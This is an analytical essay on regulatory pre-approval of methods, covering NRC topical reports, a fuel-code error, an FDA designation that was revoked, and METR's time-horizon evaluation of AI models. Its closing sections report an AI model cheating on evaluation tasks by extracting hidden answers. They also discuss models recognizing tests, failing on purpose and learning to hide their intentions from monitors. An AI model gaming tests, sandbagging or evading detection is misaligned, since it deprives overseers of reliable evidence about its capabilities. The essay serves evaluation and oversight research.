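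This is more precise than the promise about topical reports, which as worded depends on meeting every condition. It also gives the applicant more finality, because the findings are part of a regulation and anyone disputing one in a licensing hearing would generally need a waiver. But a generic finding that was too optimistic would carry over into every project that used it.

The 100 settled issues, out of 119, probably account for much less than 84 percent of the work. An issue that depends heavily on the site, such as harm to an endangered species there, can take more effort than many routine issues combined. The NRC would need to know how many hours its staff used to spend on each issue to estimate the saving properly.

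### Has it saved time?

Advocates of early review can point to Kairos Power, NuScale and TerraPower, which all submitted topical reports as well as their applications. Kairos is building Hermes, a small test reactor cooled by molten salt, in Oak Ridge, and received a second permit for Hermes 2, a pair of similar reactors next to it. NuScale's US460 is a more powerful version of its original small reactor. TerraPower is building a sodium-cooled reactor near Kemmerer, Wyoming.

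| Project | NRC accepted the application | End point | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale, original design | March 2017 | Safety evaluation, August 2020 | 41 months |
| Kairos Hermes | November 2021 | Construction permit, December 2023 | 24 months |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | September 2023 | Construction permit, November 2024 | 14 months |
| NuScale US460 | July 2023 | Standard design approval, May 2025 | 22 months |
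| TerraPower Kemmerer | May 2024 | Safety evaluation, December 2025 | 18 months |

The times aren't strictly comparable because the reviews ended at different points and covered different things. For example, a construction permit needs only a preliminary design. The comparisons within one company are more useful, but even they provide little evidence about topical reports.

The NRC reviewed Hermes 2 about ten months faster than Hermes. Both applications relied on Kairos's topical reports, so the reports can't easily explain the difference. The staff had just reviewed a nearly identical reactor at the same site and could concentrate on what had changed. They also wrote a shorter environmental assessment for Hermes 2 instead of a full impact statement. Hermes 2 is good evidence that reviewing differences saves time when the same reviewers see two nearly identical designs in quick succession.

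The NuScale comparison has the same problem. The company used topical reports for both its original design and the US460, yet the US460 review took about half as long. By then the staff were familiar with the technology, and NuScale knew what questions to expect.

It is even harder to credit topical reports for TerraPower's faster review. The NRC first planned to finish the safety evaluation in August 2026, then moved the target up to December 2025 during the review. The staff presumably knew about most of the company's topical reports when they set the original schedule. The shorter schedule more likely came from pressure to license reactors faster and the priority the agency gave the project.

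The table also leaves out the time spent on the topical reports. NuScale used eleven for the US460, and the approved version of the first came out in December 2020, 53 months before the design approval. That is more than twice the 22 months in the table, and it excludes the review that led to the first approval. Much of the work overlapped, so the 53 months don't measure effort, but they do show that an application's review time can fall simply because part of the work has moved to earlier topical report reviews.

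The earlier staff-hour figures show how this could happen. If a company submits five topical reports and each takes 3,000 hours to review, the NRC spends 15,000 hours before the application arrives. Checking the five citations during the application review takes another 1,000 hours, whereas reviewing the five subjects there would have taken 2,000 hours each, or 10,000 in total. The application review is therefore 9,000 hours shorter, but the NRC spends 6,000 more hours overall. A second application citing the same reports would save another 9,000 hours, for a net saving of 3,000.

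The first company may think an early answer is worth the extra hours it pays for. But a regulator short of reviewers should care about total hours, which the published dates don't show.

When the NRC proposed its 2026 rule on previously authorized reactors, it expected to avoid repeating the departments' technical reviews but could not estimate the benefit "in a useful way". It said the savings would depend on how many applications cited an authorization, how well the earlier review matched NRC requirements, how easily applicants could demonstrate the match, and how the commercial plant differed from the demonstration. The October announcement of the final rule also contained no estimate of months or money saved, as The Hans India's *US eases licensing path for tested reactors* pointed out.

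Those unknowns are close to three terms of the break-even formula: the number of uses (n), the share outside scope (q) and the hours needed to check each use (v). But another department has already done the first review, so R is close to zero for the NRC alone. On average, the NRC would then save F(1 − q) − v hours on a subject in each application. With F at 2,000 hours, a quarter of uses outside scope and 600 hours of checking, it would save 900 hours. If half the uses fell outside scope and checking took 1,000 hours, it would save nothing.

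The number of license applications that use an approved report could grow quickly. ExecutiveGov points to the Army's Janus program, which in August 2026 awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and operate small reactors at military bases. Any of these companies might later seek a commercial license for a similar design.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of topical reports on licensing time, and doing so from dates alone is getting harder. Since 2025 the NRC has adopted 18-month milestones, capped many fees, narrowed the advisory committee's work and settled many environmental issues in advance. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) also loosened the procedure for the hearings that the agency must hold on some applications even when nobody objects. Any of these changes could explain an unusually quick reactor license in 2027.

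The NRC's billing records might give a better answer. Because the agency charges by the hour, it must already track staff time on each project. An analyst could compare the hours reviewers spent on loss-of-coolant accidents in applications that cited an approved method with the hours they spent in those that didn't. The first group's total should include a share of the hours spent approving the method. The comparison could still mislead, because companies with simple or familiar designs may be more likely to have an approved method to cite.

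## Correcting and withdrawing approvals

An approved method that saves review time at 20 plants can also put the same mistake into 20 safety analyses. Suppose a reviewer has a 5 percent chance of missing a certain flaw in a fuel code. If 20 reviewers examined the code independently, one for each plant, about one would miss the flaw, and the others could warn that plant. If one team reviews the code for all 20 plants, there is a 5 percent chance that they all have the flaw, and otherwise none do. On average one plant is affected either way, but after a single review nobody else is looking for the flaw.

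In practice the difference is smaller. Reviewers read the same research and use the same test data, so they tend to miss the same things, and a team that reviews a code only once can examine it more closely. A shared code also has one owner who can correct it for everyone, but the correction has to be made at every plant that uses the code and in every other method that takes inputs from it. Doing this for one property of nuclear fuel took American vendors and regulators many years.

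### Fuel that conducts heat less well with use

Reactor fuel consists of ceramic pellets stacked inside metal cladding. Radiation damages the pellets and leaves new elements in them, so they conduct heat less well the longer they stay in the reactor. If a pellet produces heat evenly, the temperature difference between its center and its surface is

ΔT = q / (4πk)

where q is the heat produced per meter of fuel rod and k is the pellet's thermal conductivity. At 20 kilowatts per meter and a conductivity of 3 watts per meter per degree, the center is about 530°C hotter than the surface. If the conductivity falls by a fifth, the difference rises to about 660°C. The rod's power is the same, but the pellet now stores more heat, which will flow into the cladding if a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes.

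Vendors calculate these temperatures with fuel performance codes, and accident analysts use the results as their starting point. The older codes left out the loss of conductivity. Paul Clifford of the NRC staff explained in February 2013 that the test data on the effect were inconclusive when the staff approved those codes (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee*, 2013). The best measurements came from Halden, a research reactor in Norway where experimenters put thermometers inside fuel rods. Before 1990, the public Halden data went up to a burnup (the energy that fuel has produced) of about 40 gigawatt-days per metric ton of uranium. The NRC later let plants run their fuel to 62.

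Sam Armijo, a committee member, asked whether the old codes had already included the effect indirectly, since vendors had adjusted them to match measurements on heavily used fuel. They had, but only for some results. Vendors had good data on how much gas escapes from the pellets, and gas escapes faster from hotter fuel. A code that underestimated the temperature would have predicted too little gas, so its developers could raise the assumed rate at which gas moves through the pellet until the prediction matched the data. The temperature and the stored heat would still be wrong. The same kind of canceling error makes close agreement with a test of a whole accident unreliable.

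### How the error came to light

Researchers had evidence of the effect long before plants corrected for it. In 1992 a group published measurements showing that fresh fuel conducted heat less well the more simulated fission products it contained. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory added the effect to FRAPCON, the fuel code it maintains for the NRC, in 1997. It updated the code's equation in 2003, after tests on fuel from reactors showed a greater loss of conductivity than tests on the simulated fuel had.

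For about 12 years, the NRC had a code that included the effect while plants relied on approved codes that didn't. The staff used FRAPCON to check new vendor codes, but the old ones had already passed review.

The NRC alerted the industry in Information Notice 2009-23 on October 8, 2009. According to the NRC's later summary, the notice warned that leaving out the effect could make safety analyses less conservative than people had thought, and in particular that the cladding might get hotter in an accident. In December 2011 Westinghouse told the agency that the effect could raise the peak cladding temperature by more than 100°F (56°C) in its analysis for one plant. The staff issued a second notice on December 13, warning that some plants' calculations could exceed the limit of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Eric Leeds, who directed the NRC's reactor regulation office, said in an NRC news release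 that "Westinghouse needs to do more" to account for the problem.

The agency then asked 11 plants for their own analyses. Power Magazine reported that all 11 had calculated peak temperatures above 2,000°F and that another 23 plants used the Westinghouse models. A rise of 100°F at any of the 11 would use up more than half the remaining margin.

### The size of the correction and the time it took

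By February 2013 the staff had received 50 to 60 reports from the industry. The correction made little or no difference in some cases and a difference of 200 or 300 degrees in others. The affected codes included General Electric's GSTRM, Westinghouse's PAD4 and two from the French company AREVA (RODEX2A and TACO3).

General Electric and Westinghouse had by then corrected their analyses for boiling-water reactors by introducing new codes. The corrections for pressurized-water reactors took longer. Westinghouse had not yet submitted PAD5, its replacement for PAD4. The staff hoped to approve it in 2015, and several utilities had promised to redo their analyses between 2015 and 2017. Even on that schedule, the corrections would be finished eight years after the first notice and 25 years after the 1992 measurements.

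The schedule could also slip, because a utility may change such a commitment. Some utilities had a reason to wait, since the NRC was rewriting its emergency-cooling rule and many plants would have to repeat the analysis anyway. In March 2014, the agency published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2014) that included a section on corrective actions and reporting.

The error also affected a method that the staff were still reviewing. Westinghouse had submitted a topical report on a new way of analyzing loss-of-coolant accidents, and the staff sent the company four questions about conductivity and burnup. Westinghouse revised eight sections of the report in response, according to a document on the NRC docket.

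Clifford said the root cause was the use of old codes well beyond their suitable range. He said one could argue that the NRC shouldn't have allowed a burnup of 62 if it had data only up to 40. That seems right, so the problem was partly the NRC's failure to set a burnup limit on each code. Such a limit would have forced vendors to produce the missing evidence before plants used their fuel for longer.

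### Who has to report an error

Two NRC regulations are supposed to bring such errors to light. Part 21 requires vendors such as Westinghouse to tell the NRC if they find an error that is important to safety. Chris Jackson of the NRC staff told the committee that people interpret both "error" and "important to safety" differently.

Section 50.46 requires a plant's licensee to report errors in its emergency-cooling calculations every year, and to report significant ones separately. An error is significant if it changes the peak cladding temperature by 50°F (28°C) or more, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC requests fuel performance info from 11 nuclear plants*. The vendor's and licensee's duties complement each other, because a vendor knows its code and a licensee knows how close its plant is to the limit.

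The 50°F threshold applies to the size of the error, regardless of how close the plant is to the limit. An error of 40°F falls below the threshold but would put a plant with a calculated peak of 2,170°F over the limit. The staff would still have to act, because the plant would no longer comply with the rule. A report of a significant error doesn't automatically lead to quick action. Jackson said that an effect of 20 degrees wouldn't justify ordering a plant to do anything before 2016 or 2017, but that he might act more forcefully on an effect of 200 degrees.

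A more serious weakness is that both duties begin only when somebody decides there is an error. In the 1990s the Halden data were new evidence against an old assumption, but a vendor could read them without rerunning its approved code. Until someone reran it, there was no temperature change to report.

### Penalty, limitation, revision or withdrawal

Suppose a plant has a calculated peak temperature of 2,050°F, and its vendor finds that the approved code calculates temperatures 120°F too low for heavily used fuel. The vendor, the utility and the NRC have four main ways to respond, and can combine them.

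| Correction | What happens at this plant | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a penalty to the result | It reports 2,170°F | It works at once | Only 30°F of margin remains |
| Add a limitation on burnup | It replaces fuel sooner | The code is used only where evidence supports it | The plant has to buy more fuel |
| Revise the report | It repeats the analysis with a corrected code | It removes the cause | It can take years |
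| Withdraw the report | Perhaps nothing | New applicants can't cite the report | Existing users may keep the error |

A penalty is usually the best immediate step, and AREVA used penalties for some of its fuel calculations. But a penalty is only as accurate as the estimate behind it, which someone has to make without a finished, approved replacement for the faulty code. If the penalty pushes a plant over the limit, the plant may have to run cooler and produce less power, a possibility that IEEE Spectrum's *NRC Asks Owners of 11 Westinghouse Fueled Nuclear Plants* raised in this case. A utility whose plant stays within the limit has little reason to hurry with a permanent repair.

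A new limitation makes more sense when nobody can estimate the penalty with confidence. But imposing one on plants that already rely on the method could trigger the backfitting rule, and a utility may have planned several years of refueling around the old limit.

A revision takes time partly because one correction can require others. When the laboratory raised the fuel temperatures in FRAPCON, the predicted gas release no longer matched the measurements, so the laboratory had to change four or five other parameters to restore the match. The revision then needs its own NRC review, and its cover must state that it supersedes all earlier versions.

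Plants don't automatically switch to a revised method when the NRC approves it. Most licensees name their analysis methods in their technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the license, so switching can require a license amendment. General Electric's customers avoid this because their specifications cite a single umbrella document, which the company updates regularly. Once the NRC approves an update, all of them can use it, but a mistake in the update could reach all of them just as quickly.

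Withdrawal is mainly for obsolete reports. The NRC marks a report as withdrawn on written request, and says that nobody can then cite it in a license application. A replacement gets a new identifier to avoid confusion. Withdrawal stops a bad method from spreading, but it doesn't correct analyses that plants have already done. Clifford said the staff had difficulty revoking approval of the old fuel codes because of the backfitting rule and because plants cited the codes in their specifications and used them at every refueling. The staff therefore asked Westinghouse to include a plan for retiring PAD4 in the topical report on PAD5, so that they could approve the plan and PAD5 together.

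### A designation that lasted 46 days

In 2025 the FDA reversed a broadly similar decision much faster. Sarepta Therapeutics uses the same vector, a modified virus called AAVrh74, to carry working genes into patients' cells in several of its gene therapies for muscular dystrophy. On June 2 the FDA gave the vector a platform technology designation, which can speed up reviews of later products using the same technology. The agency revoked the designation on July 18, as Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta LGMD trials all hit by FDA hold* reported.

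Three patients had died of acute liver failure. Two were children with Duchenne muscular dystrophy who could no longer walk. The third, a 51-year-old with limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, had received a different Sarepta therapy with the same vector in an early trial, according to CGTLive's *FDA Revokes Sarepta’s Platform Technology Designation for Muscular Dystrophy Gene Therapy Vector* (2025). The FDA concluded that the evidence no longer showed that the vector could be used in more than one drug without making them less safe. It also halted Sarepta's limb-girdle trials.

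The designation had settled fairly little. To qualify, a technology must be well understood, reproducible, essential to a product and usable in several, according to AABB's *FDA Grants First Platform Technology Designation to Sarepta’s Viral Vector* (2025). Citeline's *Elevidys Helps Sarepta To First US FDA Platform Technology Designation* reported that Sarepta had offered preliminary evidence of such use and a likelihood of "significant efficiencies". The FDA had not found that every therapy using the vector was safe, and each still needed its own trials and approval. Sarepta was still preparing to apply for approval of its leading limb-girdle treatment.

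The designation was easy to revoke because no approved product depended on it. But the FDA had approved Elevidys, Sarepta's Duchenne therapy, in 2023 and 2024, and patients were receiving it. On the day it revoked the designation, the agency asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, and the company refused. AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025) reported that Sarepta halted shipments within four days.

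The FDA also had a much clearer signal than the NRC did, because patients had died, whereas an error in a fuel code has no visible effect unless a pipe breaks. But the FDA's speed doesn't show that its original decision to grant the designation was sound. The designation was the only one of its kind the FDA had granted, and BioCentury's *As Sarepta loses platform designation, pathway’s future is uncertain* (2025) said that the revocation validated earlier concerns about the decision.

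The more questions an approval settles, the more review work it saves later, but the harder it is to withdraw once products or plants depend on it. A regulator that wants to save this work should therefore set up a way to correct the approval before granting it.

### What an approval needs from the start

Every approved method needs a named owner who must keep track of new evidence, correct errors and tell users. For a topical report, the owner would normally be the sponsor. If the sponsor sells the method or goes out of business, the approval should pass to a new owner who accepts those duties. If there is no such owner, new applicants should no longer be able to use the approval.

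The regulator also needs a current list of who uses the method and which other approved methods take inputs from it. Without a list, it has to find the affected plants after it learns of the error, when time matters most. A list also saves work. When several plants reported the same error, the NRC staff tried to question the vendor once instead of asking five licensees the same questions.

Reporting triggers should cover new evidence as well as confirmed errors. Around 2010, the staff approved PRIME, General Electric's newer fuel code, on the condition that the company send a letter every five years. The letter must identify any new data and show that they don't change the code's accuracy or stated uncertainty. The staff planned to put similar conditions on future approvals.

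Members of the advisory committee disagreed about this condition. Armijo feared that the staff would receive "mountains of stuff", much of it trivial, every five years. Graham Wallis, a consultant to the committee, worried that the condition would discourage research, because every discovery would create more work. William Shack replied that a company whose new data agreed with the old could say so in the letter. Shack's view is more convincing, because writing a short letter takes far less work than reanalyzing dozens of plants. But the vendor would still be judging its own code. Joy Rempe, another member, urged the NRC to keep paying for FRAPCON and to check new data itself.

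The review that follows a trigger also needs to be quick. Michael Corradini pointed out that if the staff took years to approve each correction, licensees would put off adopting any of them. He suggested a fast review for a change of about 5 percent in a code's predictions and a full one for 10 or 15 percent. That is sensible as long as the staff also check how close each plant is to its limit.

An approval should have an expiry or review date. The NRC's LIC-500 sets none for topical reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency had recommended that the NRC consider approving codes only for fixed periods. Armijo accepted the idea but preferred about 20 years. Wallis thought even that interval would help, because a new generation of regulators would have to find out what was in a code and why.

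The right interval depends on how fast new evidence arrives. A test rod at Halden needs seven or eight years to reach high burnup, so a yearly review of a fuel code would usually find nothing new. An AI evaluation method would need a much shorter interval, because developers replace models within months. Whatever the interval, the approval should state what happens to existing users when it expires. For example, it could give them two years to move to a replacement while barring new applicants from citing the old method.

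## Pre-approving evaluation methods for AI models

A regulator could review a test of AI models much as the NRC reviews a fuel code, but the test can become too easy for frontier models within months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon. This measure is a good trial case because METR has documented the method in detail and written frankly about its faults.

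### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks in those fields, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model attempt each task several times, records each attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the results. The curve that METR (2026) uses is equivalent to

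p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The length of task that the model completes 80 percent of the time is

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is about 71 minutes. A developer could truthfully report either number for the same model, so an approved method would have to fix the success rate in advance.

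The curve also yields a 99 percent horizon, but the data don't support one. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1 percent of them faulty. The entire suite had 228 tasks at the time.

### What a submission would contain

The submission would start with the claim that the test supports, which serves the same purpose as the context of use for a drug-trial tool. METR could defend a claim such as "a model with a horizon of h hours succeeds in about half its attempts at self-contained software tasks that would take h hours for a skilled person who is new to the project."

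A much broader claim would fail. When METR applied its method to tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Ordinary research work is also harder than the test. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the company's own two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They completed 35 percent of the four- to eight-hour tasks. Yet under METR's usual scoring, an OpenAI model had reached a 50 percent horizon of about 11 hours in June.

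Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the real research tasks that AI can do. He compares the data with extrapolated horizons, so his criticism applies more to how people use the chart than to the test itself. But it shows why a regulator shouldn't let a developer cite an approved horizon as a measure of how much work its model can take over.

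The rest of the submission would have to settle choices that METR now makes partly by judgment. In the table below, a scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its successive steps.

| Part of the submission | METR's practice | What the regulator would want |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 228 in version 1.1, about 15 percent of them public | Rules for choosing tasks, and a sealed copy |
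| Prompting and tools | METR picks and adjusts a scaffold on a small development set | A list of permitted adjustments |
| Runs | Six per task in one description, typically eight in another | One number, fixed beforehand |
| Scoring | An automatic pass or fail | The scorer's error rate |
| Cheating | Software and people flag suspect runs, and reviewers rescore them | A written rule, and results under the alternatives |
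| Human baseline | Average successful times, or estimates where METR has none | Measured times for the tasks that decide the result |
| Uncertainty | Intervals from resampling tasks and attempts | Errors in the human times as well |
| Range of models | Mostly frontier models | An upper limit, and evidence for each new type of model |

METR learned how much the scaffold matters when it changed its testing software. On the same tasks, OpenAI's o3 had an estimated horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of 122 minutes with the old and 164 with the new. Random variation between runs could explain much of this, but o3 and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, scored significantly higher with the old software. It would be better for an approval to permit changes of scaffold than to name only one, provided that the tester reruns an older model with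 both the old and new scaffolds. A scaffold that suits today's models might hold back the next one, and a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities has most to fear from an underestimate.

The human baseline is weakest for long tasks, which matter most. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them, and the other times are estimates. METR's analysis suggests that 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

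Outside analysts have tried to measure how much this matters. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals for models' horizons by 14 percent. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

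So the evidence for the pace of progress across many models is stronger than the evidence for any one model's horizon. This makes the evidence less useful to a regulator, who has to decide about one model at a time.

### Guidance that already exists

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, published an initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated tests of language models. It took comments until March 31, 2026. ExecutiveGov reported that the draft covers benchmark design and reporting. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge, and adoption is voluntary.

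Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST to research on the reliability of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks near its horizon, but it always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer that knew only the 50 percent figure couldn't tell which tasks the model would reliably complete.

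In July a network of national AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), issued its own best-practice document. It doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or how to interpret the results, the two subjects an approval would mostly be about. It also doesn't cover evaluations of agents, for which it refers readers to NIST's draft and an example protocol from METR.

The UK AI Security Institute developed Inspect, the open-source software framework that METR adopted in January 2026. If many testers record their runs in the same format, a regulator's staff can check them faster, but the staff would still have to judge whether the tasks measure the right thing.

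All this guidance is useful to someone writing a submission, as the NRC's guide to accident-analysis methods is. But an approval would be a finding that the test supports the developer's claim, and an evaluator can follow good practice throughout and still produce a test that doesn't support it.

### One model with three horizons

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as the company's new flagship in June. In METR's (2026) tests, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

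| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

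The standard rule isn't cautious for a safety regulator, although it looks strict, because a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets a lower horizon and so appears less capable. Finding a hidden answer can also take considerable skill at breaking into software, which the regulator would want to know about. An approved method should therefore require all three results. If they fall on different sides of the decision threshold, the test has no valid result for that model and the regulator needs other evidence.

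METR used other evidence, the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This was a reasonable approach, but under an approval like the one described here, OpenAI could not have cited the time horizon to support that conclusion.

OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR said the review didn't change its conclusions, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator could avoid the problem by having the tester send it the results directly.

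### Draft limitations and conditions

METR's own statements supply most of what the regulator would need to write the restrictions.

| Draft restriction | Reason |
|---|---|
| Limitation: horizons of no more than 16 hours | METR calls longer measurements unreliable with this suite |
| Limitation: self-contained software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks | Horizons differ greatly between fields |
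| Limitation: the 50 percent horizon only | Other reasonable curves can double the 80 percent horizon of recent models |
| Condition: report all three treatments of cheating | Sol's results ran from 11.3 to over 270 hours |
| Condition: report the result on private tasks alone | Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7 |
| Condition: report the interval with the estimate | The choice of tasks often makes a factor of two in either direction |
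| Condition: name the version of the suite | GPT-5's horizon rose 55 percent from version 1.0 to 1.1 |

A strict reviewer might prefer a limit of eight hours to one of 16, since METR has measured human times for so few tasks of even eight hours. The lower limit would avoid repeating the NRC's mistake with fuel burnup, but it would have excluded the best model within a month. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20, 22 days after version 1.1 came out, with a horizon well above eight hours.

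### A review that lasts longer than the test

METR released version 1.1 on January 29, 2026. On May 8 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, together with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. The suite had taken 99 days to reach its ceiling. If METR had submitted it to a regulator on the day of release, the NRC's nominal review times would have led to approval on these dates:

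| NRC route | Nominal time | Date of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 3 to 6 months | April 29 to July 29, 2026 |
| Uncomplicated | 6 to 12 months | July 29, 2026 to January 29, 2027 |
| Compressed | 1 year | January 29, 2027 |
| Standard | 2 years | January 29, 2028 |

Only a three-month confirmation would have ended in time, and a new method wouldn't qualify for one. Even if this method had qualified, the approval would have been of little use. METR added seven models to its chart between the release and the end of April, which would be enough uses to justify a review under the break-even formula, but it added none in the nine days between April 29 and May 8.

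METR had a replacement by November 20, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from new evaluations. A one-year review of version 1.1 would have ended ten weeks later.

A regulator could have seen the problem coming. If a test has a ceiling of C hours, the best model has a horizon of h hours, and horizons double every D days, the test should last about

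D × log₂(C/h)

In January the best model on METR's list, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is a third of 16 hours, so the suite had room for about 1.6 doublings. METR's doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At those rates the suite would have lasted 208 or 141 days, but it lasted less than 141. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as "nearly saturated".

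By the same arithmetic, a suite would have needed a ceiling of about 250 hours in January 2026 to still be usable after a two-year review at the slower rate of progress, or about 1,570 hours at the faster rate. No task in version 1.1 was longer than 30 hours. Making the tasks longer would help only up to a point, because to measure the human time for a 1,570-hour task, METR would have to pay a professional to work on it full-time for more than nine months before the review could begin.

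The old suite still works for weaker models. It can sometimes support a finding about a strong model too, if the regulator wants to know only whether the model has passed a lower threshold, such as four hours. But a developer can no longer use it to show that a frontier model falls below a high threshold, which is the finding the developer would most want to cite.

### Errors in the test and models that recognize it

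Tests can contain errors from the start. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that developers long used to compare coding models. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, describes an audit OpenAI published in February 2026 of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems correctly might therefore have scored as low as 84 percent. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

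METR's suite needed similar repairs. Within a year of first publishing the measure, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised another 53 for version 1.1, a total of 40 percent. It usually did so because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat. Some of the revisions changed only the figure for how long the task takes a human.

Then, on March 3, it corrected a mistake in the curve-fitting software, which had included an unnecessary penalty on steep curves. The penalty made every curve too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20 percent. It came 33 days after the release of version 1.1, when a regulator would still have been reviewing that version.

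METR's account of the correction also reported that changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered the model's 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve and stretching it to the right. A reviewer should object to any method in which better performance can produce a lower score. One of the alternatives METR tried, which uses the same slope for every model, predicted held-out results better than the standard curve did.

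A model that can tell it is being tested is a harder problem, because the test itself contains no error to correct. METR saw Sol reason substantially about the evaluation environment. Suppose a model could solve 60 percent of tasks of a certain length but recognized the test and failed on purpose in 30 percent of its attempts. Its measured success rate would be 42 percent, and its horizon would appear shorter than that length. In a test of behavior, such as willingness to deceive, the model might behave better than in ordinary use.

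The same test could therefore be valid for one model and misleading for its successor. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehavior was easy to see, but said it could become more worried if a later model showed much less of it, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

An approval could require the tester to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and to repeat some tasks after removing details that reveal the test. Both checks depend on the developer. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning and had avoided training the model against that reasoning. Such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. The approval should require the developer to provide this access and avoid such training. Even then, a model might recognize a test without mentioning it.

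### Approving the procedure instead of the tasks

Advocates of pre-approval have a good reply to most of these objections. They could propose that the regulator approve the procedure for building, checking and retiring sets of tasks, rather than a fixed set. METR could then replace its tasks every few months without restarting the approval process, as General Electric does when it updates the umbrella document that its customers' licenses cite.

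The procedure would have to specify the mix of task subjects and lengths, how people check each task for errors, how many professionals attempt it, and how to analyze the results. It would also need rules for moving from one version to the next. METR already makes the comparison between versions that such rules would need. It tested 14 models on version 1.1, many of which had estimates from version 1.0, so anyone can see how the change affected their estimates.

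Suppose the approved procedure had allowed a new version only if every such model's horizon stayed within 25 percent of its earlier value. METR reported both values for seven models. Three would have met the rule: Opus 4.5 (up 11 percent), Opus 4 (up 18 percent) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (up 7 percent). The other four would have failed it, including GPT-5 and an early GPT-4 whose horizon fell by 57 percent, so version 1.1 would have needed a fuller review, even though METR believes, probably rightly, that it is better than version 1.0.

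METR explains that it had updated its tasks without rigid selection criteria, so the new ones probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. A regulator therefore couldn't have approved METR's procedure as it stood in January, because METR had not yet fixed how it would select tasks.

A retirement rule would need to give early warning. If METR had to start building a replacement once a model reached half the ceiling, Opus 4.6 would have triggered the rule on February 20, 77 days before the suite reached its limit. The replacement took much longer than that to build. A trigger at a quarter of the ceiling, or four hours, would have applied from the day version 1.1 came out.

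Under these rules, approval would still assure a developer citing a horizon that the tasks had passed stated checks, that people had timed them consistently, and that the tester had decided how to treat cheating before seeing the results. The regulator would also know how the latest version compared with the previous one. But neither would know in advance whether the next set of tasks would be hard enough, or whether success on it would predict anything about real work. Someone would have to check both for every version, so each citation would take more hours (v in the break-even formula) than with a fixed test.

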